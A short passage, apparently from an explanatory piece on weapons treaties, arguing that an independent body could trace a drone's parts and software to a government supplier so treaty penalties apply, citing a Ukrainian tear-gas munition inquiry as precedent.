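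An independent body could still be valuable in these cases, because a government might use an armed group to carry out attacks it wanted to deny. Investigators could trace the drone's parts and software to their supplier, as the Ukrainian inquiry traced the tear-gas munition through its production and supply chain. If they traced the drone to a government, the treaty's penalties could apply to that government.
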